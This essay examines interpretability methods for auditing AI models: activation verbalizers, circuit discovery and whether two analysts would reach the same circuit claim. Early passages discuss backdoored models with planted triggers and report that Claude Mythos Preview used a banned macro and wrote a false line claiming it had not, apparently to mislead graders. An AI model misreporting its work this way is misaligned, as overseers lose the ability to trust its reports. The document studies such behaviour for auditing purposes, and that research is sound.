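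Some information may never appear in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a planted trigger that makes them misbehave. Such a model may not be able to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it, and a verbalizer might not be able to either.

In defence of the method, they suggest that a verbalizer could be more honest than the model it describes, because training rewards it for conveying as much of the activation as possible. This is plausible, and a good reason to prefer its explanation to asking the model whether it is lying. But even an honest verbalizer would miss information that doesn't fit in its limited text or isn't present in the chosen layer. When Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizers for longer, reconstruction of the activations continued to improve, but the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method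 behind a maths answer.

When tools find no hidden motives in a model, developers can make that result more convincing by planting several different motives in copies of the model and measuring how often the tools find them. They can also combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as explanations, probes and searches of the training data. An auditor could then report, for example, that the tools found eight of ten planted motives but none in the original model. A motive that arose by itself might still be harder to find than any the developers planted.

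### Whether an explanation can serve as a record

Anthropic has already used activation explanations in its published assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro, a shortcut its instructions had banned, and added a line to its script saying it had used none. According to the explanations, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, but no such purpose appeared in the model's written output.

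An explanation is text, so people can date, keep and read it, but challenging it is harder. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so a second run on the same activation will produce a different text. An outsider could still challenge the first text if the developer had saved the activation, the layer and word it came from, and the exact versions of both models. Without these, a reader can only compare the text with the transcript, which doesn't test the claims about motives that auditors care about most.

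Another problem is that a verbalizer writes around 500 words or word fragments for each activation, so it is impractical to cover more than about ten thousand positions in a transcript, and somebody has to choose which ones. A developer could choose a layer and a few words that produce harmless explanations, and every document in the file would still be genuine. An outside auditor could pick the positions instead, or the developer could commit to a rule for picking them before anyone reads the results. Bazzani and Mossing covered more text with fewer explanations by averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. This helped to reveal that a model had fabricated information, as long as the stretch wasn't longer than the fabrication, but it made secret words harder to find because they showed up at only a few positions.

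Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat a verbalizer's explanations as testimony, and the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. The explanations can read like testimony because they are fluent and sometimes describe motives as a witness might. But unlike a witness, a verbalizer can't give the basis for what it writes, and its developers can't trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that produced it.

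That makes an explanation a lead for an auditor to check, and it belongs in the auditor's working file with a record of those checks. For the rigged calculator, the file would hold the transcript, the explanation and the attribution graph, and the finding that Opus used its own answer would rest mainly on the graph. For the Mythos script, the file would hold the line about macros, which anyone can see is false, and an explanation of why the model wrote it, which nobody so far has a comparable way to check.

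## Whether two analysts would find the same explanation

If a bank asks two competent auditors how its credit model works, they should give the same answer. Otherwise, the bank could hire several auditors and file whichever report it likes best. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are said to produce a particular behaviour.

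### How analysts find and score a circuit

A standard example uses GPT-2 small, an old language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To find out how it does this, an analyst can use an automated method called ACDC, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For the sentence about Mary it would go like this:

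1. Write a second prompt without the clue, such as the same sentence with three different names.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Pick one connection between two components. Run the first prompt again, but make that connection carry its activation from the second prompt.
4. If the output barely changes, delete the connection.
5. Do the same for every other connection. Whatever remains is the circuit.

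More exactly, ACDC deletes a connection $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\right) < \tau$$

Here $p_{\text{model}}$ is the full model's probabilities for the next word, and $p_{C \setminus \{e\}}$ is its probabilities when only the connections in $C$ other than $e$ carry their original activations. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The analyst chooses the threshold $\tau$. When Makou and colleagues tried the next threshold up or down, the circuit's size changed by a factor of two or three.

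Testing connections one at a time is slow, so other methods estimate all their effects at once from the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to each activation) and keep the connections with the largest estimates.

Analysts usually score a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They have to choose what to substitute for the ablated activations (commonly zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a different prompt), how to measure performance, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections.

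In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that define an ablation and compared the methods of seven well-known papers. No two papers matched on all six. They then rescored the published circuit for the Mary task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable methods, the score rose above 100% or fell below 0%. A negative score would mean that the circuit favored the wrong name.

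Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, and the circuit favours it by 2 points on both. Averaging the points first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Another scoring choice can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. When Makou and colleagues scored a partial circuit this way in their largest model, its accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

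Some of these choices change the question being answered. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny hand-built model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes information the model needs, so under that method the connection is included. Two analysts who disagreed for this reason could both be right if each had stated which question they were answering.

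### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Analysts who ask the same question about a network can still find different explanations. Méloux and colleagues showed this at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, the networks computed simple logical functions, and several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

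An invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four internal units, each of which outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- *A*: at least one input is 1
- *B*: both inputs are 1
- *C*: only the first input is 1
- *D*: only the second input is 1

The network computes ½(*A* − *B*) + ½(*C* + *D*) and answers "yes" if the result is above ¼. If an analyst sets *C* and *D* to zero, the network still answers correctly for all four possible inputs, and the analyst will report that it checks for "at least one, but not both". Another analyst who sets *A* and *B* to zero will also see only correct answers, but will report that the network checks for "the first alone or the second alone". The two circuits have no units in common. Six of the 16 possible sets of units give the correct answer for every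 input.

Stricter tests don't necessarily help. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out three requirements: a circuit should perform as the model does, removing it should destroy that performance, and it should contain nothing redundant. In the invented network, both two-unit circuits fail the second requirement because each can take over when the other is removed. The other four sets fail the third. So six explanations pass the first test but none passes all three, even though the network is completely visible and correct. The network uses two routes at once, but a method that looks for one small circuit will tend to find only one of them.

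Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, a reviewer could reject an explanation that fits badly, but couldn't use fit to choose between two that fit equally well.

Another response is to accept any explanation that predicts what the model will do, as in work on compact proofs, without requiring that it be unique. This is fine for someone who only needs a guarantee of the model's accuracy. It is less satisfactory when a company files a statement of how its system reaches decisions, because a regulator will probably read that statement as the only explanation.

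### Thousands of defensible analyses of one model

In a preprint dated 12 August 2026, Mahale measured how often such statements would conflict, using GPT-2 small and the Mary task. Mahale varied seven choices: the discovery method, what replaces an ablated activation, the kind of corrupted prompt, the performance measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

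The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two different analyses give different statements:

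$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

$N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that led to claim $c$. Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and four of them locate the behaviour in the early layers, three in the middle and three in the late ones. Then

$$F = 1 - \frac{4 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2}{10 \times 9} = 1 - \frac{24}{90} \approx 0.73$$

Mahale also proposes letting a company file a claim only if the most common claim accounts for at least $1 - \alpha$ of all the analyses, where $\alpha$ is the regulator's tolerance. The loosest tolerance in the study was 20%, so eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. Only four do, so the claim fails. A split of 8, 1 and 1 would pass, although 38% of pairs would still disagree.

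The real results were close to the failing example. The flip rate was 73.2%, out of a possible maximum of 88.9% with nine different claims. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the total), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). These two claims are contradictory descriptions of the same model doing the same task.

A regulator might hope to solve this by standardising one of the choices, so Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

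| What the analyses have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| The same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The same replacement for ablated activations | 70.1% |
| The same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Any size, but the claim doesn't mention size | 57.3% |
| The same size, and the claim doesn't mention size | 27.1% |

Standardising the performance measure helps more than standardising any other single choice, but most pairs of analysts still disagree. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing big circuits with small ones. If circuit size were fixed and analysts made no claim about it, they would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about where the behaviour is located.

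Circuit discovery does find something real, since discovered circuits of equal size disagreed on 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen ones. But the 27.1% is an average, and disagreement varied widely with circuit size. All the discovered circuits with 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model's total, led to the same claim, and so did all those with 5,000. Random circuits that large also always agree, so we learn little about the model from this agreement. Among discovered circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed at each size.

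### How far the result reaches

This single-author preprint studies one old model on one task, and Mahale acknowledges that the result might not hold for larger models. Just over half of the surviving analyses also use the same performance measure, because the threshold rule rejected 0.3% of the analyses that used it and 78% of those that used another.

The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight. Real analysts probably copy popular settings from one another, which would make them agree more often. That agreement wouldn't be very reassuring if the popular settings were poor.

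A bigger limitation for auditing is that the claims in Mahale's study concern only a circuit's location and size. Someone checking the husky classifier wants to know whether it relies on snow, and may not care which layers detect it. Two analysts could disagree about the layers and still both find that removing information about snow changes the label. The study doesn't show how often analysts would disagree about what information a model relies on.

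Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, a small model with a different architecture, and fixed in advance what would count as success. Mahale had not yet run it as of the August paper, and no result appears to have come out by early October 2026.

Li and Subramani (2026) found similar evidence in newer models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they applied two discovery methods to five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the fraction of all their parts that appear in both. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

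They also found that many circuits weren't specific to their task. With one of the methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating circuits for other tasks. An auditor who found such a circuit in a credit model could truthfully report that the model needs it to assess loans, but the model might need the same components to do almost anything. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but they varied so much between prompts that a typical prompt's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the task's overall circuit.

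Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, likewise report that every extraction method they tested produced highly unstable circuits. They recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and publishing a measure of stability with the result.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

The main objection to Mahale's conclusion is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues make a good case that this happens. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and varied how common the words were.

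Separate runs on equally common words gave different circuits. In the largest model, the circuits from two such runs had an average overlap of 0.385, yet each worked about as well on the other run's test data as on its own. Circuits for rare and common words also differed, and in the larger models the ones for rare words were usually bigger. Since circuits differed even between runs on equally common words, this does not by itself show that the models copy rare words in a special way.

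The researchers then took the connections that had appeared for only one range of word frequencies and added them to a core that all the circuits shared. The average benefit for words outside that range was 81% to 97% as large as for words within it, so connections found only for rare words, for example, did not help mainly with rare words. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, which was bad at the task.

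As a check, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, and the models used different components for each rule. The researchers' method detected the difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would match on 58% of prompts by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 in Mahale's study, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

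The same correction weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their case therefore depends on the experiments with added connections and the shared core, which are more convincing.

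But a kappa near zero doesn't prove that two circuits use different mechanisms. Many of Mahale's circuits were very small, and the smallest got only about half the prompts right. A circuit that poor barely explains the model, and comparing its mistakes with another poor circuit's may reveal little about how the model works. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the large, accurate circuits, but these made few mistakes to compare.

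The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues used one careful procedure and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the procedure. Even if Makou and colleagues are right about GPT-2 as well, and the model has one mechanism, a regulator could still receive two conflicting reports, one about early layers and another about late layers. To avoid this, analysts would have to describe what the circuits have in common instead of listing the parts that one run selected.

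One way to find the common part is to run many analyses and keep what recurs. *The Parliament in the Model* describes a method called CIRCUS, which varies the discovery method, examples and threshold, and keeps connections that appear in more than half the runs. Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping the majority, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. Keeping the majority can fail when a model has two equally good routes. If half the runs on the invented network found *A* and *B* and the other half found *C* and *D*, no unit would appear in more than half the runs, so the consensus circuit would be empty.

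### What analysts would have to write down

Mahale suggests a procedure for companies that want to file a claim about a circuit. The company would list every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. It would then run the analyses and report the flip rate, the share of analyses that produced the most common claim, and the number of analyses it discarded. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are correct.

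The company could skew the result because it draws up the list of settings. In the example with ten analysts, it could include only the settings of the four who said "early layers" and report perfect agreement. A standards body or an outside auditor should therefore choose the settings. The company could also allow only very large circuits, which all agree, so the filing should also report how often random circuits of the same size agree.

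*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared standards across the field. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because they had used different methods. A hospital or bank waiting for an audit can't count on another research project to resolve such a disagreement.

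They don't offer a finished rulebook. Going by their examples, an analyst's file would need to record:

- the hypothesis, and whether the analyst chose it before or after seeing the results
- how the result changes with different corrupted prompts and ablations
- results on random or complete sets of data, including the failures
- what the same method finds in a random model or with scrambled labels
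- a causal test of any claim that rests on a correlation
- the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims that each conclusion depends on

The last item would let a reader trace a conclusion back to a particular plot or experiment. If someone later showed that an assumption was false, everyone relying on the conclusion could receive a warning. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for this, where researchers would also post failed replications and small corrections that now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. They cite a 2001 biology standard that set out the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment (which measures the activity of many genes at once) so that others can interpret and repeat it.

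Such a file matters even to someone who trusts inspection completely. Without it, a second analyst who finds a different circuit can't tell whether the first analyst made a mistake, asked a different question or found another pathway in the same model.

Some researchers worry that standards would be too restrictive for a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of a good study. Their platform has no users yet, and they leave open who would govern and enforce the standards. They also acknowledge that exhaustive testing could require too much computing power for the largest models. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.
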